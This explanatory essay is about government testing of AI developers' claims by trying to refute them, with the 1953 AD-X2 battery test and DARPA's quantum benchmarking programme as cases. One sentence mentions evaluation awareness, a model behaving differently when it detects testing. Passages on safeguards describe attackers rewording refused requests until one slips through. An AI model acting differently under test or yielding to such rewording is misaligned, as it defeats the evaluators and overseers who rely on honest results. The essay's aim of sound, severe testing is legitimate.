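# Government Testing of AI Developers' Claims by Attempted Refutation

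## What it means to test a claim by trying to refute it

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models publish claims about their capabilities and safety. A capability claim is that a model can do something, does it at a stated rate, or does it better than its rivals. A safety claim is that a model cannot or will not do something harmful, or that the risk of it doing so is below a stated level. Customers and governments rely on both kinds of claim, and often the company making the claim also chose the test behind it. In falsification-oriented testing, outsiders check a claim by working out what they would expect to see if it were false, then looking for that evidence with a test that would probably find it. The US government tested a battery additive in a similar way in 1952, and a political dispute over the results followed in 1953. American and British agencies now use this approach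 to test frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of capability.

In an invented but typical example, a developer announces that its new model fixes 80% of the faults that users report in business software. One unfixed fault would not refute this claim, because it allows for one failure in five. A score of 65 out of 100 might, but the developer could answer that the 100 faults were unusually hard, that the testers wrote poor instructions, or that they gave the model ten minutes when it needed an hour. Some of these replies may be right. However, if the developer could give one of them whatever the result, no test could refute the claim.

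Testers first have to specify which faults and which version of the model the claim covers, what tools, time and number of attempts the test allows, and what score would count against the claim. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of nine countries and the European Union. Its guide, *Best Practice* (2026), similarly advises evaluators to define precisely and in advance what they are measuring, partly because the definition limits what anyone can later claim from the score.

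### Four kinds of claim

One sound demonstration is enough to establish the claim "the model can do X." The model must have done X itself, without a human steering it and without finding the answer online. A single failed attempt is much weaker evidence and does not settle the claim, because the testers may be at fault. Elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, time and computing budget, is easy to do badly. A prompt that suits one model can severely impair another's performance, and safeguards may make a model refuse a task that it could do. The International Network also warns that the same model can have materially different capabilities depending on which company hosts it, for instance because some hosts compress it to save money. It advises evaluators to compare a few early results with the developer's published scores and to investigate any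 large gap. Repeated failure under serious, documented elicitation does make the claim hard to believe.

"It does X 80% of the time" is a statistical claim, so a single success or failure is little evidence for or against it. Results refute the claim when they would be very improbable if it were true. The wording of the claim also matters, because many developers report a score that counts a task as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds. A model that solves a task on half of its attempts will solve it at least once in four independent attempts about 94% of the time, so a developer can honestly describe that model with either figure.

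The claim that a model beats its rivals is refuted if a rival does as well or better on the same tasks under equal conditions. Equal conditions can reasonably mean giving every model the same prompt or giving each model the prompt that suits it best. The International Network's guide requires the same scoring for all models but lets the prompting depend on what the evaluators want to learn. If a developer spends weeks tuning prompts for its own model and runs the rival on default settings, the difference in scores mostly reflects the tuning. A lead can also be due to chance. If two models each solve about 80% of a separate set of 100 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of nearly 6 points, so a 3-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better. Giving both models the same tasks usually makes the comparison more precise.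 Item response theory, a method that estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulty together, can also help, and US evaluators applied it to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

One counterexample refutes the claim that an AI system cannot or will not do X, but tests can never prove it. The range of possible inputs to a capable model is effectively unlimited, so no finite set of tests covers it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) distinguishes safety research from ordinary AI research on this basis: ordinary research shows what a system can do, while safety research has to show what nobody can make it do.

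Poor elicitation makes a true capability claim look false and a false safety claim look true. A developer that wants to report that a model cannot help build a weapon can get that result by testing the model with little effort. Outside testers therefore matter most for safety claims, and their own effort needs the closest inspection when they test those claims.

### Popper's falsification and Mayo's severe tests

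The logic behind these differences comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, whose *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* appeared in German in 1934 and in English in 1959. Popper started from the observation that no number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but one black swan contradicts it. He concluded that a scientific theory must rule something out, and that scientists should look for what it rules out. He also saw that statements of the form "there is a such-and-such", by contrast, can be verified by a single find but not refuted by any failed search. "The model can do X" is a statement of this form. Probability statements were harder for him to deal with, since no finite run of results strictly contradicts them. Scientists have to adopt a rule about how improbable a result must be before they treat it as a refutation.

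Before Popper wrote, the physicist Pierre Duhem had raised an objection to testing by refutation. A theory makes predictions only with the help of other assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that something is wrong without showing what. In an AI test, the other assumptions include the prompt, the software that runs the model and the program that grades its answers. Popper answered with a rule against making changes whose only purpose is to save the theory. The equivalent in AI testing is pre-commitment, which means fixing the tests and the rule for judging them before seeing any results. The International Network uses the term preregistration and describes a demanding version, in which evaluators write, review and approve the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before they begin setting up the model. Pre-commitment prevents the developer from calling the tasks unfair after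 seeing the results, and the testers from moving the pass mark.

Popper had less to offer on how much a claim gains by surviving a test. Deborah Mayo, an American philosopher of statistics, sets out an answer at length in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). On her account, passing a test is evidence for a claim only if the test would probably have exposed the claim if it were false. If the procedure would have produced agreement either way, she calls the result "bad evidence, no test". Suppose a developer asks its model a thousand times, in plain words, for instructions to make a nerve agent, and the model refuses every time. If the safeguards fail only when someone disguises the request, the model would refuse all thousand plain requests despite being unsafe. The refusals therefore show how the model handles plain requests but are hardly any evidence that it is safe.

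Navaie applies the same standard to AI safety research, treating safety claims as conjectures that must survive severe tests. By that standard, the 0.1% of cases a system failed matter more than its benchmark score of 99.9%. Neither philosopher resolves one difficulty. To judge whether a test was severe, testers need some idea of how the claim might be false, and nobody has a complete list of the ways a claim about a new kind of system could be false.

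### Two calculations

The developer in the example claimed an 80% success rate. Suppose testers draw 100 fresh tasks of the kind the claim describes, and the model solves 65. If the true rate is *p* and the tasks are independent, the standard error of the score on *n* tasks is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which is 0.04, or 4 percentage points, when *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 100. The score is 15 points, or 3.75 standard errors, below the claimed rate. A model with a true rate of 80% would score 65 or lower about once in 3,000 such tests. Either this score was a very unlikely result, or the claim is false for these tasks under these conditions.

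A score of 75, by contrast, lies only 1.25 standard errors below the claim, and a model with a true rate of 80% would do that badly about one time in eight. Mayo's question also applies to a pass. Suppose the testers decide beforehand to reject the claim if the score falls below 72, two standard errors under 80. A model whose true rate is 75% would fail this test only about one time in five. Passing is therefore decent evidence that the true rate is not 60%, but poor evidence that it is not 75%. With 1,600 tasks, the standard error shrinks to 1 point, the cut-off rises to 78, and a 75% model would fail almost every time.

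This arithmetic assumes that the tasks are a fair sample of what the claim is about, which is rarely true of real collections of tasks. In a report on the statistics of AI evaluation, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used data from 22 frontier AI models on three well-known tests to try out generalised linear mixed models, statistical methods that can account for differences in difficulty between tasks. It found that these methods often measure the uncertainty in a score more precisely than current techniques.

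The other calculation concerns a claim that something almost never happens. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So *n* trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For example, 300 such trials support a claim of "below 1%", and 3,000 are needed to support "below 0.1%".

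The 3/*n* rule shows that testing quickly becomes impractical as the claimed failure rate falls. Low failure rates still matter, since a model that fails on 0.1% of requests and handles a million a day fails a thousand times a day. Navaie mentions commercial aviation's design target, a chance of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, which is why aviation regulators also rely on analysis of the design. Navaie offers the number only as an analogy, since AI lacks aviation's accident records and well-defined ways of failing.

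The 3/*n* rule does not hold when an attacker adapts, because it assumes that the requests in the test and the requests in later use come from the same source. Suppose one wording in a million gets past a model's safeguards. Three thousand requests drawn at random would miss it 99.7% of the time, and the testers would correctly report a failure rate below 0.1%. An attacker, however, can read each refusal, change the wording and try again. Once a wording works, he can use it every time and post it for others, and the safeguards then fail against him close to 100% of the time. Running more trials of the same sort helps very little, and 3,000 slight variations on one refused request may amount to only a handful of independent trials.

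Testers can respond by playing the attacker themselves, a practice called red-teaming. If they find nothing, they can report only what skills and access they had and how many hours they searched. That is useful, but it does not give a failure rate. Even without an attacker, a model can skew the statistics if it detects that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves differently.

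### Benchmarks, hidden tasks and repetition

Both calculations assumed that the model had not seen the tasks before. Many published scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let people compare models. If a benchmark is public, its tasks or their answers may be in the internet text that developers train models on. This is called contamination, and it inflates the score because the model may be recalling answers it could not have worked out. Mayo warns against this kind of test, because a weak model would pass it too.

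The usual remedy is a held-out test, whose tasks the developers have not seen. In the stricter version, the tester sequesters the test, keeping both the data and the scoring under its own control. But everyone else is unable to inspect hidden tasks for mistakes and must trust whoever holds them.

Testers can themselves spoil a fresh set of tasks by adjusting their prompts until the score stops rising, because the final score then partly reflects the adjustments. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests splitting the tasks into three parts with no overlap: two to five tasks for initial exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for one final measurement. Using more tasks for tuning leaves fewer for the final measurement, which is a problem when experts have to write each one by hand.

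Even a clean benchmark covers only part of what people want to know. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance in January 2026, acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective. These tests favour skills that a computer can grade.

Replication is an independent repetition of a test or result by people other than those who reported it. Popper insisted on something similar. He held that a few stray observations do not overthrow a theory and that scientists should demand an effect others can reproduce. A single reported result for an AI model can mislead because a software bug may have caused a failure or a leaked answer a success. Replication seems to be rare in AI safety research. In a small pilot study, Navaie looked at ten papers on alignment, the field that tries to keep AI systems' aims compatible with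 human values. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 30% for the share of papers that do, and Navaie's slightly different formula gives 27.8%. Ten papers classified by one person are thin evidence for an exact figure, but they are enough to make it doubtful that the practice is common.

### Who does the testing

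In Britain the main tester is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025. In the United States NIST, part of the Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and runs its own evaluations. It also houses the centre that tests frontier models, originally called the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as MeriTalk reported in *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence* page. By 12 October, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026),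 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the centre's remit, which has barely changed since 2025. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and assesses foreign models. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). DARPA, the US defence research agency, tests the promises of quantum computing companies by examining their plans through its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative. Outside government, non-profit groups such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research)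 evaluate frontier models and review what developers have written about their risks.

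## The US government's test of a battery additive, 1953

The National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, spent several years testing Battery AD-X2, a powder its maker sold as a treatment for failing car batteries. The Bureau found no useful effect. The maker rejected the results, and many of his customers sided with him. In March 1953 the Secretary of Commerce, whose department ran the Bureau, forced the Bureau's director, Allen Astin, to resign. The fullest account is *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter from NIST's history of the agency.

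Jess Ritchie, a former bulldozer operator, made the additive, AD-X2, at his small company, Pioneers, Inc., in Oakland, California. He had the support of Merle Randall, a respected chemist who was an emeritus professor at the University of California and co-author of a standard thermodynamics textbook. AD-X2 was supposed to cure sulfation. When a lead-acid battery discharges, fine crystals of lead sulfate form on its plates, and charging turns them back into working material. If the battery stands discharged for a long time, the crystals grow into a hard mass that is difficult to charge. Ritchie's advertising claimed that AD-X2 restored about 70% of discarded sulfated batteries to service and made batteries last two and a half times as long as normal.

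### What would have refuted the claim

Many sulfated batteries recover without any additive if someone repeatedly charges them slowly and then discharges them. Ritchie also instructed customers to charge slowly, so a dead battery might revive after a dose of AD-X2 whether or not the powder worked. By Mayo's standard, such a revival is no test of the powder. It would count against Ritchie's claim if treated and untreated batteries went through the same charging and ended up in the same condition.

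The Bureau expected that result because it had tested battery additives since 1919 and had never found one that helped. Its chemists found that AD-X2 consisted of partly dried magnesium sulfate and sodium sulfate, better known as Epsom salt and Glauber's salt, which the Bureau had tested many times. Ritchie replied that his product also contained trace elements, which he refused to name, and that results for other mixtures did not apply to it. As NIST points out, the Bureau had to prove a negative. Whatever test it ran, the company could answer that a different one would show the benefit.

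Secrecy made the Bureau's position worse. Its policy was to test branded products only when another agency asked, and to avoid naming them in public. George Vinal, who ran its battery work, tried AD-X2 on two batteries in January 1949 but kept the results inside the Bureau, and that June he answered a request for a test as if he had not already run one. In 1950 the Bureau broke its policy and let the National Better Business Bureau, a private body that campaigned against misleading advertising, name AD-X2 in a bulletin that went out in some 50,000 copies. Ritchie's distributors complained to Congress, and by early 1952, according to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2024), 29 members had contacted the Bureau.

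### The June 1952 test

Astin, who became acting director in autumn 1951, tried to end the argument by testing AD-X2 with a procedure that Ritchie supplied and called the "suicide test". On 23 May 1952 Astin wrote to Ritchie that if the results did not show that the product was useful, he would expect Ritchie to concede that nobody had been able to demonstrate its value. If they showed that it worked, the Bureau would have to change its position. This was an early form of pre-commitment, although a gap in it later became apparent.

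The National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953) describes the test's design. The Bureau obtained 25 heavy-duty bus batteries that had been stored for about four years. Ritchie approved 16 of them as sulfated but mechanically sound, and staff rewired these into 16 pairs of six-volt batteries. Astin used random numbers to choose half the batteries for treatment. He and one helper from outside the battery laboratory then added the powder with nobody else present, and only Astin knew which batteries had received it. In ten pairs, either both batteries were treated or neither was. In the other six, only one battery was treated, which allowed a more precise comparison because the two had the same history.

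Staff charged all the batteries for about four days and recorded their temperature and the specific gravity of the acid (its density relative to water, which rises as a battery charges). They then discharged 22 batteries and took the other 10 apart so nine judges could compare the plates. Ritchie had predicted that the treated plates would hold soft, porous material firmly attached to its metal grid, while the untreated plates would disintegrate under pressure. The electrical results, averaged per battery, were as follows.

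| Measurement | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in specific gravity, same-treatment pairs | 0.198 | 0.214 |
| Rise in specific gravity, mixed pairs | 0.175 | 0.194 |
| Total energy delivered, same-treatment pairs (watt-hours) | 205.7 | 200.6 |
| Total energy delivered, mixed pairs (watt-hours) | 211.5 | 212.3 |
| Energy delivered at 300 amperes, same-treatment pairs (watt-hours) | 127.3 | 133.2 |
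| Energy delivered at 300 amperes, mixed pairs (watt-hours) | 124.5 | 131.7 |

The differences in total energy were well within what chance would produce. In the mixed pairs the standard error was about 1.5 watt-hours, so the test would probably have detected a gain of even 5 watt-hours, a little over 2%. The statistically significant differences all went against the additive. Treated batteries charged slightly less well and delivered about 5% less energy at 300 amperes, roughly the current needed to start an engine. The judges, who included Ritchie and his assistant, could not tell the two groups of plates apart, and Ritchie's own ranking favoured neither group.

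The test was weaker evidence about how long batteries last. In March 1953 the Bureau took the remaining batteries out of storage and put them through seven more cycles, after which the total output of the two groups differed by less than 0.2%. The test still covered far less than a battery's working life. The historian Joseph Martin (2025) lists this among the points on which sceptical laypeople could fault the laboratory work.

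Ritchie did not concede. His original procedure told staff to remove acid and add water whenever the specific gravity rose above 1.280. The Bureau had objected that the powder itself raised the reading slightly, so staff might dilute only the treated batteries. Astin thought that he and Ritchie had agreed on a limit of 1.325 a few days before the test, but they had not put it in writing. On two of the three charging lines the final readings averaged about 1.31, between the two limits, so the choice of limit affected how staff ran the test. Ritchie called the change "a ruinous deviation" and listed nine others. The Bureau answered that his representative had been present throughout the test and that Ritchie had never asked to stop it. Ritchie could not have made this argument about the limit if both sides had signed a protocol, but it is hard to see why a powder that supposedly revived dead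 batteries in ordinary garages would fail because of such a small difference in the acid.

### Testimonials and the MIT tests

Ritchie's main evidence was his customers' experience. Some ran large fleets of vehicles and kept reordering, and the Better Business Bureau in Oakland had never received a complaint about him. Two of the six main military sites that tried the powder also reported good results. Martin describes how scientists at the National Bureau of Standards explained such results. The instructions told users to clean the terminals, top up and stir the acid, and charge the battery slowly, and these steps could improve a weak battery by themselves. The Army had run a field test on 200 batteries, leaving some untreated for comparison, and found no benefit. Astin told senators that a fleet owner's experience would mean something if he treated half of his batteries, used both halves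 in the same way and checked them every month. He added that if the Bureau of Standards had put AD-X2 in all of its test batteries, it would have had the same experience as Ritchie's customers.

Tests at a second laboratory then appeared to contradict the Bureau. Blake O'Connor, who worked for the Senate's small business committee, asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to test AD-X2, and a team under Harold Weber finished testing in December 1952. On 18 December the committee published a summary with a commentary by Keith Laidler, a chemist who had been Ritchie's consultant and was now advising the committee. Laidler wrote that the tests showed "beyond reasonable doubt" that the material was valuable. The committee left out a comment by James Beattie of the MIT team, who said AD-X2 certainly affected a battery's behaviour but he could not connect the effect with any benefit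 in normal use.

The two laboratories had tested batteries under different conditions. MIT used very dilute acid, which is found only in batteries that are flat or nearly flat. When the National Bureau of Standards repeated the work, it could confirm only one of MIT's eight findings, that treated cells gave off smaller bubbles while charging. In further experiments it found a slight increase in output when the acid was very weak and the discharge slow, but this disappeared with acid of normal strength or at high current. A plain mixture of the two salts had the same effects as AD-X2, which was evidence against Ritchie's secret ingredients. The Bureau concluded that MIT's results did not necessarily conflict with its own. MIT had shown that the powder had some effect, but not that it made batteries work better, as Ritchie's advertising claimed. Weber himself told the Senate committee in June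 1953 that nobody could draw definite conclusions about the product's commercial value from the MIT experiments.

### Astin's dismissal and the case for the market

The Post Office relied on the Bureau's tests when it issued a fraud order against Ritchie's company on 24 February 1953 and began returning his mail to the senders. Sinclair Weeks, Commerce Secretary in the new Eisenhower administration, had promised a better climate for business. Weeks had been a director of a company that used AD-X2 and believed it had saved an expensive battery. He and the chairman of the Senate committee, Edward Thye, asked the Postmaster General to lift the order, who suspended it after three days. On 24 March Weeks's assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, told Astin that Weeks wanted his resignation. Weeks's associates told reporters that Astin would have had to leave even without the dispute, according to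 Physics Today, but Weeks's public statement was almost entirely about AD-X2.

Weeks defended himself before the Senate committee on 31 March, saying that the Bureau had not been objective enough, "because they discount entirely the play of the market place". Thye made the same argument in June, when he told Astin that people who kept buying the product could not all be fools. Repeat purchases are some evidence that the product worked, since these buyers were spending their own money and knew batteries well. But a product can sell well for years without working if buyers have no untreated batteries for comparison.

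Weeks's other argument, about the Bureau's power, was stronger. The Bureau officially neither approved nor condemned products, but its findings could lead the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, to act against a company, or the Post Office to cut off its mail. A small business could rarely afford to fight back. NIST calls this analysis largely accurate. When a senator pressed Astin on the point, he answered that the Bureau only found facts and that other agencies did the regulating. This was true, but a company still had no practical way to appeal the Bureau's findings.

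### Reinstatement, review and rulings

As many as 400 of the Bureau's staff threatened to leave, and the physicists' professional society warned that the affair would make it harder to recruit scientists into government. Weeks also wanted the National Academy of Sciences to review the Bureau's work on AD-X2, but the Academy's president, Detlev Bronk, refused unless Astin stayed for the time being. Weeks relented on 17 April, the day before Astin's resignation was due to take effect, and made the reinstatement permanent in August. Astin remained director until 1969.

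The Academy's committee reported on 30 October 1953. Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953) quotes its conclusions that the Bureau's tests were "excellent" and that the data supported the Bureau's position that AD-X2 was "without merit". The committee recommended no more tests. At the committee's request, the Bureau had already added AD-X2 to three of six batteries in its own power supply and put all six back into service. After ten and a half years, the treated batteries had on average 3.5% of the capacity of the others, although six batteries are too few to prove much.

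The legal cases went better for Ritchie. The Postmaster General cancelled the fraud order on 20 August 1953, before the Academy reported, because the evidence conflicted and did not prove that Ritchie intended to deceive. The FTC charged him with false advertising in March 1954 and heard evidence in 103 sessions. Its examiner decided that the users' testimony offset the scientific evidence, and the full commission dismissed the complaint on 16 May 1956. Ritchie then advertised AD-X2 as tested and approved by the government, and in September 1960 the FTC ordered him to stop. He also sued the government for $2.4 million but dropped the case in 1961. A test can refute a claim about a product without showing that the seller is dishonest, and the officials who decided these cases did not have to accept the Bureau's finding.

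Martin therefore sees the outcome as a political and institutional victory for scientists, not a result of the strength of their facts. Because the Bureau was part of the Commerce Department, Weeks and Sheaffer had control over it while they were taking up the complaint of the company whose product it had tested. They could remove its director and stop him from publishing. On 4 March 1953, three weeks before he asked for Astin's resignation, Sheaffer ordered the Bureau to stop giving out information on battery additives. NIST found no sign that anyone ever lifted the ban. Only the Commerce Department could release the Bureau's full test report, dated 16 April, and NIST did not approve it for public release until October 2015. In 2026, the government also limited what its AI testing centre could publish.

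Another committee, which Weeks had set up to review the Bureau as a whole, recommended that the Secretary and the director share responsibility for policy on testing commercial products. The aim was to keep the Bureau's scientists out of political disputes. The Bureau eventually stopped such testing altogether.

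## DARPA's tests of quantum computing companies

DARPA is evaluating machines that nobody has built yet, which is harder than testing a product already on sale, as the National Bureau of Standards did with AD-X2. Several companies say they will soon have "utility-scale" quantum computers, DARPA's term for machines whose computational value exceeds their cost. In July 2024 DARPA launched the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI) to find out whether any of them could build one by 2033. The agency has evaluated more than 20 organisations, and by October 2026 six companies had reached the last of QBI's three stages.

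### What the companies have to be right about

A conventional computer stores information in bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of the two. For a few kinds of problem, such as simulating molecules or factoring the large numbers that protect encrypted data, this allows methods that need vastly fewer steps. The main obstacle is noise. If a qubit goes wrong once in 1,000 operations, which is typical today, a calculation of 10,000 operations will run without an error only about once in 22,000 attempts, and useful calculations are much longer than that. Engineers therefore group many physical qubits into one logical qubit and correct its errors throughout the calculation. A machine is fault-tolerant if it can do this reliably. Engineers disagree about what to make qubits from, and QBI's entrants variously use superconducting circuits, trapped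 ions, neutral atoms, spins in silicon and photons.

*Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2026), DARPA's invitation to new entrants, says that for most proposed uses, nobody has rigorously compared a quantum computer with the best conventional alternative, and that it is unclear when, or whether, anyone can build a large enough machine. A company therefore has to be right about both what its computer would be worth and whether it can be built. According to *Stage A QBIT Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), DARPA will generally measure that value in dollars but expects each company to describe how to calculate it for its own design. This gives the companies some influence over the standard they have to meet.

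"Some company will build a utility-scale quantum computer by 2033" is one of Popper's "there is" statements with a deadline. One working machine would establish it, but rejecting 20 companies would not refute it, because another might succeed. DARPA can refute it conclusively only by waiting until the end of 2033. A single company's plan is easier to refute, since every essential part has to work. If the error rate is too high, or nobody can manufacture an essential component to the required standard, the plan fails. DARPA's testers look for such faults years before the deadline. The company can then change its plan and ask DARPA to look again.

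### Two earlier programmes

QBI grew out of two DARPA programmes, which its then deputy manager, Micah Stoutimore, described in the slides *The Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI)* (2025). In the Quantum Benchmarking programme, researchers studied whether a very powerful quantum computer would be useful to industry. They estimated how many qubits and operations different applications would need, such as developing corrosion-resistant materials and rocket fuels or breaking a widely used form of encryption, and tentatively concluded that large machines could be useful. DARPA announced the other programme, Underexplored Systems for Utility-Scale Quantum Computing (US2QC), in February 2022 to find out whether anyone could build such a machine soon. It looked for promising approaches that the rest of the field was not examining closely.

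In PostQuantum's *DARPA's Most Rigorous Quantum Evaluation Is Led by Its Least Proven Contenders* (2026), the consultant Marin Ivezic recounts which companies DARPA chose and dropped. In January 2023, DARPA selected Microsoft, Atom Computing and PsiQuantum, a start-up that plans to compute with photons. It added QC82 later that year, but by January 2024 it had dropped both QC82 and Atom Computing. Atom Computing had a working machine and had just announced an array of 1,180 qubits, among the largest at the time, while neither Microsoft nor PsiQuantum had publicly shown even one logical qubit on its own hardware. DARPA wanted neglected designs that could grow to a useful size unusually quickly, and other groups were already studying neutral atoms, which Atom Computing used. Ivezic infers that the testers were not grading companies on their current hardware.

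Joe Altepeter, the physicist who ran US2QC and founded QBI, was known inside DARPA as a "quantum skeptic". As a reviewer of quantum proposals, he had measured his success by how much public money he saved. Breaking Defense's *DARPA 'quantum skeptic' challenges industry* (September 2024) quotes him as saying that his team would "do our best to disprove anybody who steps through our door". If the team failed, DARPA would become the company's advocate inside government and tell other agencies, "we tried to break it and we failed". By Mayo's standard, the value of that recommendation would depend on how hard the team had tried to find a flaw.

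Altepeter also distrusted the usual measures of progress. In Breaking Defense's *DARPA plans 'major expansion' of quantum computing push next month* (2025), he compared using them to judging space programmes by the greatest height reached, which would rank someone on a ladder above engineers testing a rocket motor on the ground. QBI therefore ignores gradual improvements in the best existing machines and examines each company's route to building a useful one.

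### The three stages

| Stage | What DARPA examines | Expected length | Maximum payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The concept for a utility-scale computer | 6 months | $1 million |
| B | The research and development plan, its risks and the prototypes it needs | 12 months | $15 million |
| C | Whether the company can build the computer as designed and operate it as intended | About 36 months, adjusted to the company's plan | $300 million |

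Applicants first submit a short abstract. Under the 2026 rules, those DARPA invites to continue give a one-hour presentation and then answer questions for two hours. The 2033 deadline is less strict at this stage than QBI's stated aim suggests. In its published answers to applicants, DARPA advises a company that expects to deliver in 2036 to describe what it will have achieved by 2033 and how it might speed up.

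In Stage A the company writes a report on its concept, defends it in person in the fourth month and revises it after hearing the testers' comments. The government team then presents its own understanding of the design. This is sensible, because a company could otherwise dismiss criticism by saying that the testers had misunderstood its machine. Stage B covers the company's plan for getting from its present hardware to the finished computer. Altepeter said that DARPA would examine dozens of aspects of the plan, from error correction to the business case.

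In Stage C, DARPA's team moves from reviewing documents to testing components and prototypes, partly in its own laboratories and partly by overseeing the company's staff in theirs. For example, the team will test several generations of IonQ's machines against the company's road map under an agreement that runs through 2029 (Edwards, 2026, *DARPA Adds 4 Companies to QBI's Final Stage*).

DARPA's payments in any year of Stage C may not exceed half the cost of the company's development work that year. Altepeter said, more strictly, that he would only work with companies that were spending more than DARPA. The rule discourages firms from entering just for the grant, and it requires somebody else to risk a large sum too. However, a company may spend heavily because it is rich or good at raising money, so its spending is weak evidence about the design.

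### The test team and its scoring tree

By July 2025 the test team had more than 293 experts from DARPA and 11 partner organisations, according to Stoutimore, who called it the largest of its kind in the world. Their combined time equalled 137.5 full-time jobs, so the average member spent a little under half of their working hours on the team's work. Many keep their posts at government laboratories, such as Los Alamos and the Air Force Research Laboratory, or at government-funded research centres.

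In Stage A, the team's systems engineers evaluate the whole design for completeness and quality, its physicists study selected parts in depth, and its applications specialists estimate what the machine's calculations would be worth.

The systems engineers score each concept on a tree with three roots: what the computer consists of, how it works, and how the company designs and plans it. These divide into 16 branches and then 50 leaves. For example, one branch covers components and subsystems, and one of its leaves requires a description of the whole system with a diagram. They give each item one of five grades: "does not meet" the criteria, "partially meets", "meets", "exceeds" or "greatly exceeds". Stoutimore's sample scorecard also includes noise models, the connections between subsystems, supply chains and costs.

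Severe testing requires testers to have some idea of how a claim might be false. The tree partly meets this need by giving them a long list of places to look, including dull ones that a company might prefer to pass over. But the grades measure how well a company has described its machine, compared with what DARPA expects at that stage of design. A company could earn good grades on 49 leaves and still have described a computer that cannot work because of the fiftieth. The physicists have to catch such cases in their analysis.

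DARPA also leaves promotion to the next stage to "the government's discretion". That is a looser commitment than Astin made to Ritchie in 1952. A single pass mark might not work for designs that rely on such different physics, but without one it is hard to tell whether DARPA applied the same standard to each company.

DARPA also lacks an equivalent of the untreated batteries that the Bureau used for comparison in the battery test. It has no set of plans that it knows to be hopeless, so it cannot easily measure how often its team would approve one.

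### From 18 entrants to four promotions

In April 2025 DARPA named 15 companies for Stage A and was finishing contracts with three more. They ranged from small start-ups to large firms such as IBM and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, and seven of the 15 were foreign. "I did not expect we would get this many," Altepeter said in Breaking Defense's *DARPA adds 18 companies to spooky science Quantum Benchmarking Initiative* (2025). Google joined them in September.

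DARPA announced in *Stage B Selection* (2025) that eleven companies had entered Stage B by 6 November 2025. On 7 October 2026 it moved four of them to Stage C: Atom Computing, IBM, IonQ and the Australian company Diraq, which makes qubits in silicon. Microsoft and PsiQuantum were already in Stage C. They had entered through US2QC, whose last phase had the same technical goals, so they had never competed with IBM or IonQ for a place. On 8 October 2026 the other seven companies were still in Stage B, and Google and the French firm Quandela were in Stage A.

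These numbers do not give a reliable failure rate. Seven of the 18 original entrants, including Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Rigetti, were missing from Stage B in November 2025, but DARPA said then that companies were on different schedules and more would probably advance. The clearest rejections were the two in US2QC, and one of those companies, Atom Computing, is now in the final stage. It may have improved its plan since it was rejected, and QBI, unlike US2QC, does not require an approach to be underexplored. Altepeter had always said that rejected companies could return and that he would be "thrilled to be proven wrong". This policy protects good ideas from mistaken rejection but also gives weak ones several chances to pass.

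Altepeter had not expected any company to reach Stage C, but by March 2026 DARPA was much more optimistic. Stoutimore, who was taking over from him, said in DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate hype from reality* (2026) that it "now seems likely" that somebody would succeed by 2033, though it was unclear who. DARPA has since written on its programme page that at least one company is "more likely than not" to succeed, reasoning that different technologies and companies face different obstacles.

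This implies little about any one company. Suppose six companies each have an 11% chance of success and their chances are independent. The probability that all six fail is 0.89⁶, or just under 50%, so it is slightly more likely than not that at least one will succeed, even though each will probably fail. If success depended mainly on an obstacle common to all six, the chance that any would succeed would fall towards 11%. One problem they share is the need for applications in which a quantum computer beats conventional machines by enough to pay for itself. Two of the six efforts are also not fully separate, because Microsoft is supplying Atom Computing with error-correction codes and help with algorithms, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*.

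DARPA's statement is still interesting evidence, because the programme's founder expected the companies to fail and its staff have seen unpublished data. But the statement is the testers' forecast, and no company has yet shown in Stage C that it can build the machine.

### Findings that stay inside government

DARPA keeps applications confidential. Under its rules, it "may" tell an applicant why it rejected an abstract, so even the applicant has no right to an explanation. DARPA shares its evaluation results with other parts of the US government, but the public mainly learns which companies have advanced. The public does not know why DARPA dropped Atom Computing and QC82 from US2QC, and PostQuantum can only suggest reasons.

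A company that completes a stage disappears from the public list of participants until it has a contract for the next one. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the list whether DARPA has rejected the company or is still negotiating with it.

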